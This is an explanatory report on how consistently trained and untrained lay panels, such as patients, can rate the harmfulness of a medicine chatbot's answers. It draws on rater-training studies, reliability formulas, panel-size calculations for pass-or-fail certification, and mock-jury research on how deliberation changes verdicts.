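A certifier could train patients to rate the medicine chatbot's answers by defining five levels of severity and giving an example of each. The patients would then score practice answers and hear, for instance, why leaving out a warning about pregnancy counts as severe.

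Gorman and colleagues combined four studies with a total of 471 students. Of these, 302 received this training and the rest watched a general video about assessing performance. Like lay raters, most of the students had never rated another person's performance. The training's effect varied little between the universities that gave it. It helped most with recognising poor performance, which is encouraging for certification, where raters mainly have to notice failures. But the students scored only two videos, one of a strong manager and one of a weak one, so the studies show little about borderline cases.

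*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than four times as many studies as an earlier one, found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The size of the improvement depends on how accuracy is measured. It was among the largest for Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores across the people being rated.

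Like the consistency ICC, correlation ignores differences in how strict raters are, and training can widen those differences. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, raters of spoken English ranked speakers more consistently after training but differed more in strictness. A certifier that trains its patients therefore still has to check how strict each one is.

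### Which part of the training works?

Some parts of training can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the parts separately. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching raters the content of the standard increased their agreement with one another, but they were no more accurate than a control group. A certifier that only explained its definition of harm might therefore get raters who agree more but are no more accurate.

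Feedback takes a lot of work, because someone has to determine the right score for each practice item and explain it. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that working raters seldom get immediate feedback on their scores for this reason. A certifier could avoid repeating the work by using the same practice answers for every panel, and could also use some of them in a qualification test.

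The "right" scores are open to doubt. Researchers usually measure accuracy against expert ratings, but Gorman and colleagues point out that experts often disagree and that studies define the "true score" differently. For their own material, three experienced graduate students scored each video separately and then agreed on final scores. If one of the three psychiatrists had written the practice scores for mental health chatbots, the patients would have learned that psychiatrist's view of disclaimers.

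### Mixed results with professional raters

Results are weaker in medicine, where senior doctors learn to assess trainees. In *Rater Training in Medical Education*, Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020) found 14 studies that compared trained raters' scores with those of a control group or with their own earlier scores. Ten showed no effect, including all four on technical skills such as suturing.

In one of those four, the researchers randomly assigned 47 surgeons to watch a frame-of-reference training video or receive no training. The surgeons then scored videos of ten trainees stitching and tying knots. Agreement, measured by the ICC, was somewhat higher in the trained group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten trainees to score, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Vergis and colleagues rate the 14 studies as poor to moderate in quality overall,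 and the only one they call high-quality found a clear improvement.

A later trial with 16 surgeons also had mixed results. *Impact of Rater Training on Residents Technical Skill Assessments* (2022) reports that trained surgeons used more of the rating scale and distinguished better between strong and weak performances. Their agreement with consensus scores was higher than that of untrained surgeons on one procedure (0.65 versus 0.57) but slightly lower on the other (0.71 versus 0.73). The trained surgeons still disagreed so much with one another that the paper recommends consensus ratings over individual ones for high-stakes examinations.

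Training may do little for people who already rate well. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, studied 36 physiotherapists who had never scored this type of practical examination. Half received two 90-minute online sessions of discussion and feedback, and the others studied the scoring chart by themselves. The table shows their average agreement with the correct scores, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

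| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained raters | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All self-study raters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, below 0.6 at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Self-study, below 0.6 at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, 0.6 or above at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Self-study, 0.6 or above at the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Across all 36 raters, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the self-study group, but it did among the weak raters, who began below 0.6. People selected for a low first score tend to do better the second time even without help. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the weak raters in the self-study group were back near their starting level a month later. The strong raters gained nothing from training, but there were only eleven.

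Like the weaker physiotherapists, patients would probably have a lot to learn about the scoring. But the physiotherapists already knew the procedure they were watching, and a short course will not teach patients pharmacology. Patients could finish the course agreeing on what "dangerous dose" means and still not know which doses are dangerous.

Detailed guidelines could partly make up for patients' lack of medical knowledge by giving them facts to look up. With a table of maximum doses, the twelve patients could have caught the painkiller answer that they all marked as safe. This works only for errors that the guideline writers anticipated.

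### Does experience help on its own?

Raters might also improve simply by doing the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again about three weeks after first labelling them. All were trained in the definitions beforehand. After the first round, they could ask questions in a calibration session, but the organisers used no example texts, to avoid influencing particular judgments.

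Agreement between the raters hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.319 before training and 0.327 after, although they became faster and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the non-experts. A certifier should therefore not take non-experts' growing confidence as evidence that they are becoming more consistent.

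Markiewicz and colleagues nevertheless think the raters, especially the experts, may have become more competent. Raters described intentions and consequences in more detail the second time, and language models learned slightly more from the later labels. With 30 labelled examples, a model's overlap with the majority labels on the other dialogues was 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones. The study had no agreed correct answers to check the raters against, so it cannot establish whether they became more accurate. The raters received no feedback, which may have limited their progress. Tiredness may have limited it too, since they reported a heavier workload in the last round.

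Individual raters in the study were also inconsistent between rounds. The average alpha between a person's first and second sets of labels was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. Raters were most consistent on techniques that involve specific behaviour. On average, they repeated 74.5% of their "flattery" labels in the second round, but only 40.8% of their labels for "liking", a vaguer category. This suggests that a certifier would get more stable ratings by asking whether an answer "tells the patient to stop a prescribed medicine" than by asking whether it "undermines treatment".

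### How long does training last?

The longest-lasting effect in the medical studies came from a four-day workshop for hospital doctors. Vergis and colleagues report that the doctors' agreement was still better eight months later. Watari and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their study remained after a month. They also cite earlier work in which students stayed accurate for two weeks after two 45-minute sessions.

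Watari and colleagues' follow-up test was easier than a real examination because it reused three videos that the raters had already scored. The trained group had also discussed two of those videos during training, so memory may explain some of the lasting improvement. The score of 0.72 straight after training is better evidence that the raters could apply what they had learned, because that test used new videos.

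Raters' standards drift even without training. Markiewicz and colleagues cite the hate speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues as evidence that people agree less with their own earlier labels as time passes. If a certifier uses the same patients for a year, it should have them score a few reference answers before each new chatbot and retrain those whose scores have changed. Rereading the guidelines would probably not be enough, since the physiotherapists who studied alone lost nearly all their improvement within a month.

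### Whose view does a trained panel express?

Critics can object that training produces agreement by replacing the public's view with that of whoever wrote the guidelines. The raters in Röttger and colleagues' experiment presumably had opinions as varied as those of the descriptive group, but they set these aside to follow detailed guidelines. A panel trained this way cannot tell a certifier what patients consider harmful, and having twelve patients apply the same rules may add little to having one careful employee apply them.

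The loss is greatest for raters with unusual standards. Stamovlis reports that Bernardin and Buckley recommended frame-of-reference training especially for people who rate in an idiosyncratic way. Yet *Guidelines* (2017), a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, points out that personal standards are not necessarily unhelpful. For example, an assessor who is an expert in patient-centred interviewing may give that skill far more weight than colleagues do. On the chatbot panel, a carer might mark down every answer that assumes the patient can read small print on a packet. If the standard used in training doesn't cover this problem, the carer will learn to ignore it.

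Defenders of training can reply that certification needs a fixed standard anyway. A company has to know the requirements before it applies, and should not face a different idea of harm each time the certifier recruits new patients. A written standard also makes the certifier more accountable. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read and challenge explicit guidelines, whereas nobody can inspect the private standards of twelve untrained raters.

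This reply justifies training a panel that gives the verdict. It doesn't answer the complaint that the public has lost its say, because the people who write the guidelines will have decided many of the hard cases before any patient sees them.

Making its rules clearer doesn't let the certifier avoid value judgments either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend training when raters disagree because of mistakes, clearer wording when the rules are ambiguous, and deliberation when raters' values differ. But they add that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Their example is a policy that asks AI systems to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make precise without deciding whose understanding of those words counts. A rule that a medicine chatbot must not "alarm patients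 unnecessarily" has the same problem, since some patients want to hear about every rare side effect and others would rather not.

### Who should write the standard?

If the certifier wants the patients' own views, nobody should give them a detailed definition of harm. The standard could instead fail a chatbot if patients, on average, consider more than 25 of its 100 answers harmful. The people who write the standard would still have great influence, because they would choose the limit and decide who counts as a patient. Training should then cover only how to do the task, such as judging the chatbot's answer rather than the question that prompted it. The certifier would also need many more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item takes dozens of people, if not hundreds.

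If the panel is to apply a written standard, patients need a say in drafting it. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs when marginalised people have no part in writing them. In Myanmar, the raters helped to develop the labelling procedure, and local lawyers then reviewed the guidelines. The lawyers asked for a complete list of protected characteristics, because a few examples would leave too much to each rater's judgment, and for a distinction between attacks on politicians' identity and criticism of their decisions. The researchers made both changes. The lawyers were also concerned that whether a post is demeaning can depend on how its target takes it. No wording could settle that, so the researchers relied on the raters' knowledge of the country.

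Drafting rules can also reveal why people disagree. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes participatory design, in which the people concerned help shape the work, as an underused way to find the sources of disagreement in hate speech labelling. Patients, carers and pharmacists could rate a sample of the chatbot's answers, explain their disagreements and turn the points they settle into rules.

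The patients who draft the standard should be a separate group from those who apply it to a particular chatbot. Watari and colleagues' raters worked out their scoring criteria in discussion, which suited a single examination with known correct scores. If every certification panel did this, each applicant would face a different standard. The certifier should apply the same version to every applicant until it publishes a revision.

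The certifier can still find out what the standard misses by asking the panel for two sets of ratings. Before training, the patients say which answers they personally consider harmful. After training, they rate the same answers by the rules, and only these ratings count towards the verdict. Suppose nine of the twelve patients call a blunt answer about a cancer drug harmful before training, but no rule prohibits it. The chatbot would not fail because of that answer, but the drafting group would have a reason to consider a new rule.

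## How large must a panel be before its verdict repeats?

About a dozen patients can usually rank a chatbot's answers by harm in a fairly stable order. A pass-or-fail verdict is harder to repeat. If the chatbot is close to the limit, the certifier may need dozens or even hundreds of patients before a new panel would probably reach the same decision. Having a small panel rate more answers helps little.

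### How averaging raises reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows how much more reliable a panel's average is than one member's rating.

Suppose that ratings vary for two reasons. The answers differ in how harmful they are, with variance S, and each rater adds an error, with variance E. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from the answers:

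r = S / (S + E)

If the certifier averages the ratings of k people, the differences between answers remain, but the variance of the error falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

R = S / (S + E/k)

Measured as shares of the total variance, S is r and E is 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the usual form:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The lay raters of generated images in the DIVE study had a reliability of 0.24. The formula gives these values for panels of similar raters:

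| Raters | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 13 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

The required panel size depends heavily on how reliable a single rating is. To reach a panel reliability of 0.80, a certifier would need 5 raters if a single rating had a reliability of 0.45, as among the Wikipedia raters, but 23 if it were 0.15.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula by collecting 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then repeating the exercise. Reliability between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rating figure.

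The formula also explains why the averages of Ross and colleagues' two groups correlated at 0.895 even though individuals agreed poorly about the German tweets. It predicts a correlation of 0.89 for groups of 25 and 31 people with a single-rater reliability in the middle of the range that Ross and colleagues found.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **The raters' errors are independent.** If all the patients miss the same overdose, the formula treats their shared mistake as part of the real difference between answers, and a larger panel would only repeat it more reliably.
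- **New raters come from the same population as the old ones.** A reliability measured among young volunteers may not hold for a panel of older patients.
- **The new answers vary in harmfulness as much as the old ones.** A safer chatbot, whose answers are mostly harmless, would need a larger panel to reach the same reliability.
- **The panel's result is an average.** Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. The formula also applies strictly to the ICC, so using it on the DIVE figure treats that figure as an approximate ICC.

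### When opinion on one answer is divided

Sometimes a certifier needs to decide whether a single answer is safe, such as one that leaves out a warning about pregnancy. Suppose 60% of the public would call it unsafe. A majority of nine randomly chosen people would call it unsafe 73% of the time and safe 27%. Two such panels would reach the same verdict with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, not much higher than the 0.5 expected if each panel tossed a coin.

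The table shows how often two panels would agree, depending on how divided the public is.

| Share of the public that would call the answer unsafe | Two panels of 3 | Two panels of 9 | Two panels of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| 70% | 66% | 82% | 97% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% | over 99% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A panel of nine is plenty if four in five members of the public agree. If the public splits 60 to 40, a panel needs about 65 people for its verdict to match the majority view 95% of the time, and if the split is 55 to 45, it needs about 270. When an answer divides the public this closely, the certifier would do better to report the share of patients who objected than a verdict that another panel might reverse.

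Another drawback of taking a vote on every answer and then counting the harmful ones is that a larger panel can change the expected verdict as well as make it more stable. Suppose that 30% of patients would object to each of a chatbot's 100 answers, and that the chatbot fails if more than 25 are judged harmful. One patient would mark about 30 answers as harmful, so the chatbot would fail. A panel of three, deciding by majority, would find about 22 harmful answers, and a panel of nine about 10, so the chatbot would pass with either panel.

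Averaging the patients' individual counts avoids this problem, because the expected average is 30 whatever the size of the panel. In the calculations below, a chatbot therefore passes if patients mark, on average, at most 25 of its 100 answers as harmful.

### Why more answers cannot replace more raters

Random errors on single answers mostly cancel out over 100 answers, but a rater's strictness does not, because it shifts all of that person's ratings in the same direction.

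A rating can be split into three parts: how harmful people in general consider the answer, how strict the rater is, and a residual that covers everything else, such as a moment's inattention or an unusual reaction to that answer. If the same K raters judge the same N answers, the error in the panel's overall average has this variance:

error variance = strictness variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

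The number of answers appears only in the second term. Suppose strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points, so a patient typically marks about 10 more or 10 fewer answers in every 100 than the average patient. Differences in strictness then give a panel of nine an error of 10/√9, or about 3.3 points, however many answers it rates.

The residual adds to this. If a quarter of all marks are "harmful", the total variance of a mark is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, or 1,875 in squared percentage points. Suppose that 24% of this, or 450, comes from differences between answers, in line with the DIVE figure. Strictness accounts for 100, which leaves a residual of 1,325. The panel's typical error, meaning the standard deviation of its average, would be:

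| Raters | 20 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 points | 6.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 9 | 4.3 points | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 1.0 point |

Ten times as many answers would barely help the panel of nine, while recruiting 21 more people would nearly halve its error.

The assumed spread of 10 points has some support. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author each judged whether the same 50 AI answers to medical questions expressed an appropriate level of uncertainty. They approved 52%, 54% and 70% of the answers, a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Their kappa was 0.64, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement, but if certification had required 60% of answers to be appropriate, the system would have failed with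 two of the raters and passed with the third. Three raters are far too few to estimate the spread well, and part of the spread is residual noise.

Differences in strictness between raters could matter more than this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI models as essay markers and found that these differences accounted for 16.7% of the total variance in scores. If the share were the same for patients, their strictness would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and a panel of nine would have a standard error of about 6 points. But the share depends on the material being rated as well as the raters.

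### Agreement on ranking but not on level

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues recruited 124 crowdworkers to judge 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another (*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, 2026). Each conversation received about five usable sets of ratings on 18 qualities.

A single rating had a reliability of 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the ratings raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. But an intraclass correlation (ICC) that does not model raters' strictness separately was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers agreed on how the conversations ranked, but that some workers rated consistently more strictly than others.

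Differences in strictness probably explain only part of this contrast. The 0.30 figure already counts them as error, so they alone cannot explain a fall to zero. The zeros may partly reflect a problem in fitting the statistical model.

The study also found that ratings of most of the qualities rose and fell together, as if people were repeating one general impression. Asking one patient ten questions about an answer may therefore provide much less information than asking ten patients one question each.

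Differences in strictness between reviewers hid improvement in an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recorded interviews that the company's reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter colleague began to score about half of each batch. Their scores on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Average scores therefore levelled off, although the agent's performance, adjusted for reviewer strictness, improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

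This adjustment was possible because the first reviewer had scored every batch. A certifier that recruits entirely new patients for each applicant has no shared reviewer to link its panels. It could keep a few patients on for the next panel and use their ratings to compare the two. This assumes that the returning patients' strictness doesn't change and that the certifier distributes answers among patients at random.

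Differences in raters' strictness matter less when the aim is to rank several systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Some were harsher than others, and one might call an error major that another called minor. Rankings were most repeatable when the same translator judged every system's version of a text, because a harsh translator then marked down all the systems.

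*Generalizability theory*, a statistical method for separating the sources of variation in ratings, has one reliability coefficient for how items rank and another for the level of their scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates both with simulated data in which three AI models score 120 pieces of writing by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions. When one model repeated its ratings with the same wording, they matched closely, with a typical alpha of 0.93. But as a guide to what other models and wordings would give, a single rating had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for level.

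Asking one model five times raised the reliability for level only to 0.71, while asking three models once each raised it to 0.82. By the same logic, a certifier gains more reliability by adding new patients than by having the same patients rate everything again.

Kishore also points out that the coefficients rise if the raters are treated as fixed, meaning that the results aren't meant to apply to other raters. A certifier could treat its twelve patients this way and ignore the error from their strictness, but it could then certify only that these twelve people found the chatbot acceptable. That is of little use to anyone else who takes medicines.

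### How to spend a fixed number of ratings

Several studies have simulated how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated human ratings that resembled real datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' dataset of online comments. They also simulated the output of two AI models that predict such ratings. One matched the human raters' pattern and the other was slightly distorted, so a good test should show that the first was better. For many ways of scoring the models, five to ten ratings per item were too few to show this reliably. When the score was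 the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's rating and the human average, the test needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, for data sorted into categories, the best way to divide the budget between items and raters per item depends on how the models are scored. One set of simulations used the DICES ratings of chatbot conversations. When the score compared the full spread of opinion on each conversation, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 people judging each of about six conversations. When a model only had to match the most common label, the best design had one person judge each of 1,000 conversations.

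Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a different person, so neither accounted for how strict each rater was. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling raters together with all their ratings from the DICES dataset, in which every rater had judged every conversation.

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two measures that compare the spread of opinion, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. The true optimum might be higher, because 100 was the largest number tested. For matching the most common label, the best number remained 40. However, the same 5,000 ratings gave weaker evidence that one model was better, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045.

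A certifier should not use these numbers to set its panel size, because the simulations test whether one model predicts human ratings better than another, and none includes a fixed pass mark. A design with 100 raters and 10 conversations may distinguish two models, but ten conversations are a poor sample of what a chatbot tells its users.

To estimate how a chatbot behaves in general, the certifier has to allow for the luck of which answers it drew. This adds a third term to the error variance, the variance between answers divided by N. With the same variances as before (450 between answers, 100 for strictness and 1,325 for the residual), four ways of collecting 1,000 ratings compare as follows:

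| Patients | Answers | Ratings per answer | Answers per patient | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1.7 points |

The certifier does best with many patients who each rate a few answers. Recruiting and training so many patients costs more, and ten answers each are too few to show whether a patient is unusually strict.

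The last design gives the most accurate overall average, but only one patient sees each answer. If that patient overlooks a dangerous answer, it goes unnoticed, which is a serious weakness when the chatbot discusses medicines. The certifier also could not measure how much patients agree. A design with 100 patients, 100 answers and ten ratings per answer avoids both problems, though its overall average is somewhat less accurate.

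### False passes and false failures

An error of three points doesn't change the verdict if the chatbot is 20 points from the limit. To see what happens closer to the limit, suppose twelve patients each rate the same 100 answers. The chatbot's *true share* is the percentage of these answers that patients would mark as harmful, averaged over the whole patient population. A *false pass* occurs when the true share is above the 25% limit but the panel's average is not. A *false failure* occurs when the panel's average is above the limit but the true share is not.

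With the variances used before, the panel's typical error is √(100/12 + 1,325/1,200), or 3.1 points. With 50 patients, it would be 1.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| True share | Passes with 12 patients | Two panels of 12 agree | Passes with 50 patients | Two panels of 50 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 22% | 84% | 73% | 98% | 95% |
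| 24% | 63% | 53% | 75% | 62% |
| 26% | 37% | 53% | 25% | 62% |
| 28% | 16% | 73% | 2% | 95% |
| 30% | 5% | 90% | under 1% | over 99% |

If the true share is 26%, the chatbot should fail, but more than a third of panels of twelve would pass it, as would a quarter of panels of 50.

The certifier can reduce false passes by requiring a margin below the limit. If the margin is 1.645 times the typical error, a chatbot exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. With 12 patients, this margin is 5 points, so a chatbot would pass only if they marked, on average, at most 20 answers as harmful. A chatbot with a true share of 20%, well within the limit, would then fail about half the time. With 50 patients, the margin would be 2.5 points, and the same chatbot would pass about 95% of the time. A company confident in its product would therefore have a reason to pay for a larger panel.

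Halving the margin requires four times as many patients. If every patient rates all 100 answers, a margin of 3 points takes about 34 patients, 2 points about 77, and 1 point more than 300.

Which error is worse depends on the system. A false pass for a medicine chatbot could injure someone, while a false failure delays a useful product and costs the company money. A certifier worried about both errors could set a margin on each side of the limit. With twelve patients, it would pass the chatbot at an average of 20 or below, fail it at 30 or above, and recruit more patients for any average in between.

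The certifier can estimate the typical error from its own panel by dividing the standard deviation of the patients' individual totals by the square root of the number of patients. This estimate includes both strictness and residual noise, but it is rough with only twelve people. If their totals had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 7 and 17. Data from many earlier panels would give a more reliable estimate, provided the patients and the type of chatbot were similar.

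Letting a company reapply can undermine even a carefully chosen panel size. With no margin, a chatbot with a true share of 26% has a 37% chance of passing with any one panel of twelve, and a 75% chance of passing within three attempts, each with a new panel. If the certifier instead pooled the ratings from all three panels and made one decision, the chance would be about 29%.

Pooling several panels' ratings makes sense only if the chatbot did not change between panels, and the provider may not know whether it did. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied changed even between its recorded updates. They estimate, with little precision, that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its quality was as large as the biggest change seen after any update. A certifier that wants to pool panels should therefore have them rate the same saved set of answers,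 or recruit them within a few weeks of one another.

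## Does discussion make lay panels more consistent?

Averaging cancels raters' errors only if the raters make them independently. The patients on an audit panel would normally talk to one another, so one confident member could lead them all into the same mistake. Discussion brings panel members' judgments closer together, but a certifier needs to know whether a second panel discussing the same chatbot would reach the same verdict. The best evidence comes from mock juries, whose verdicts were more repeatable than one person's rating but probably less so than the average of six people's private ratings.

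### What jurors agree on before they talk

Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages (meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victim), and the other awarded none.

Such verdicts could differ because jurors disagree about right and wrong, or because they turn the same moral judgment into different sums. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, found mostly the second. In their experiment, which *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes for a legal audience, 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county each read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes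 the severity of the injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely it should be punished on the same scale, and a third named a sum in dollars.

These people never met, so the researchers simulated a jury by drawing twelve answers at random for one version of a case and taking the median. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated it with fresh draws, and correlated the two sets of verdicts. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the last row shows those of a later experiment in which real groups deliberated.

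| Juries | Outrage | Punishment rating | Dollar award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people, simulated | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 30 people, simulated | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 6 people, after discussion | not asked | 0.69 | 0.24 |

Panels of thirty people naming a sum of money were less consistent than panels of twelve rating punishment. Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, White and Hispanic respondents also ranked the cases almost identically on punishment, with correlations of at least 0.96 between the groups' average ratings.

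A certifier should not expect figures this high. The simulated juries' average punishment ratings ranged from about 0.5 to 5.1 on the seven-point scale, so the cases were easy to tell apart. A decent chatbot's answers are mostly harmless, which makes them harder to tell apart. Correlation also doesn't measure whether one group is stricter than another. Women wanted punishments 0.37 points more severe than men did, and Sunstein and colleagues say that people agreed more on the ranking of cases than on the absolute numbers. They also limit their claim to product liability and leave open whether people would agree as well about sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

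### Why an open-ended scale gave erratic answers

The 0-to-6 scale has a description at each end, so people know roughly what the numbers mean. A dollar scale has a fixed zero but no upper limit, and jurors have no guide to what a moderately bad case is worth. When psychologists ask people to rate the loudness of sounds on this kind of scale, they usually supply a *modulus*, a reference sound with a given number. Without one, each listener makes up their own reference point.

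Two jurors can agree that one case is two and a half times as bad as another and still award very different amounts. If one juror awards $100,000 and $250,000 and the other awards $1 million and $2.5 million, their awards for the worse case differ by $2.25 million.

The data fit this explanation. In the later experiment, differences between cases accounted for only 1% of the variation in individuals' dollar awards. When the researchers took logarithms of the awards, so that doubling an award counted the same at any level, the share rose to 31%. That is close to the 34% for punishment ratings, which used a bounded scale, so people agreed about the proportions between awards nearly as well as they agreed about the ratings.

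A harm panel should therefore use a bounded scale with a description at each end. Asking patients how many people an answer could injure, or how large a fine it deserves, would risk the same problem the jurors had. If the certifier needs an open-ended number, it can set the modulus by giving patients a reference answer with a value attached. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less among people who had seen typical awards or a few examples.

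Another option is to have the panel give a rating and someone else convert it. Sunstein and colleagues estimated a formula that turned a simulated jury's punishment rating into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the whole sample's median award than the sums juries named directly, and the typical error fell by more than half. Patients could rate severity from 0 to 6, and a published rule would set what each level means for the certificate.

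People who saw a case on its own tended to place it near the middle of the scale. When they had other cases to compare, they rated serious ones higher and mild ones lower. Patients should therefore see a few reference answers before they start. Some cases had a mild and a severe version that differed only in the customer's injury, and people found the company's conduct equally outrageous in both. The injury affected only how much punishment they wanted, and only slightly. A panel asked whether an answer is "unacceptable" might therefore agree closely while judging the chatbot's behaviour and overlooking the damage it could do.

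### What happened when juries deliberated

The same three researchers then ran the experiment with real discussion. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) report that discussion made already erratic dollar awards more erratic. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, watched a video of one of fifteen injury cases and privately wrote down either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum in dollars. They then had 30 minutes, in juries of six, to reach a unanimous verdict, and afterwards repeated the process with the other kind of answer.

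Verdicts from different juries correlated at 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. Both figures may overstate consistency, because the analysis left out the 108 juries, out of 509, that failed to agree in time on one or both verdicts. Agreeing on a punishment rating first did little to make the award more predictable. Among juries that agreed on a rating of 4, the middle 80% of awards still ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

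These juries had half as many members as the simulated ones, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.69 does not show that discussion made ratings less reliable. A better comparison uses people from the same experiment. Differences between cases explained 34% of the variation in individuals' punishment ratings and 53% of the variation in juries' ratings, so a jury was more reliable than one juror. But if six people's private ratings each had a reliability of 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 6 × 0.34 / (1 + 5 × 0.34), or 0.76, which is higher than even the more favourable jury figure of 0.69. The calculation is rough, and the juries might have done better with more time or a different voting rule. It still suggests that the certifier would have got steadier verdicts by averaging the six private ratings without any discussion.

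### How discussion moves the level

Discussion also changed how severe the verdicts were. The table gives five of the fifteen cases.

| Injury | Mean punishment rating, individuals | Mean punishment rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman hurt by molten sulphur | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Disabled man hurt by faulty wheelchair lift | 4.54 | 5.42 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
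| Driver hit by train at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Secretary ill from a computer monitor | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Child burned while playing with matches | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

Juries were harsher than individuals in the serious cases and more lenient in the mild ones. This is *group polarization*, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. (Earlier, "polarized" described ratings that cluster around two separate points.) Dollar awards mostly moved up because they can't fall below zero. About a fifth of jury verdicts were at least as high as the highest figure any member had privately written down.

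In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews the book that grew out of this research. One of the main findings he lists from its roughly twenty experiments is that deliberation increased both the size and the variability of awards.

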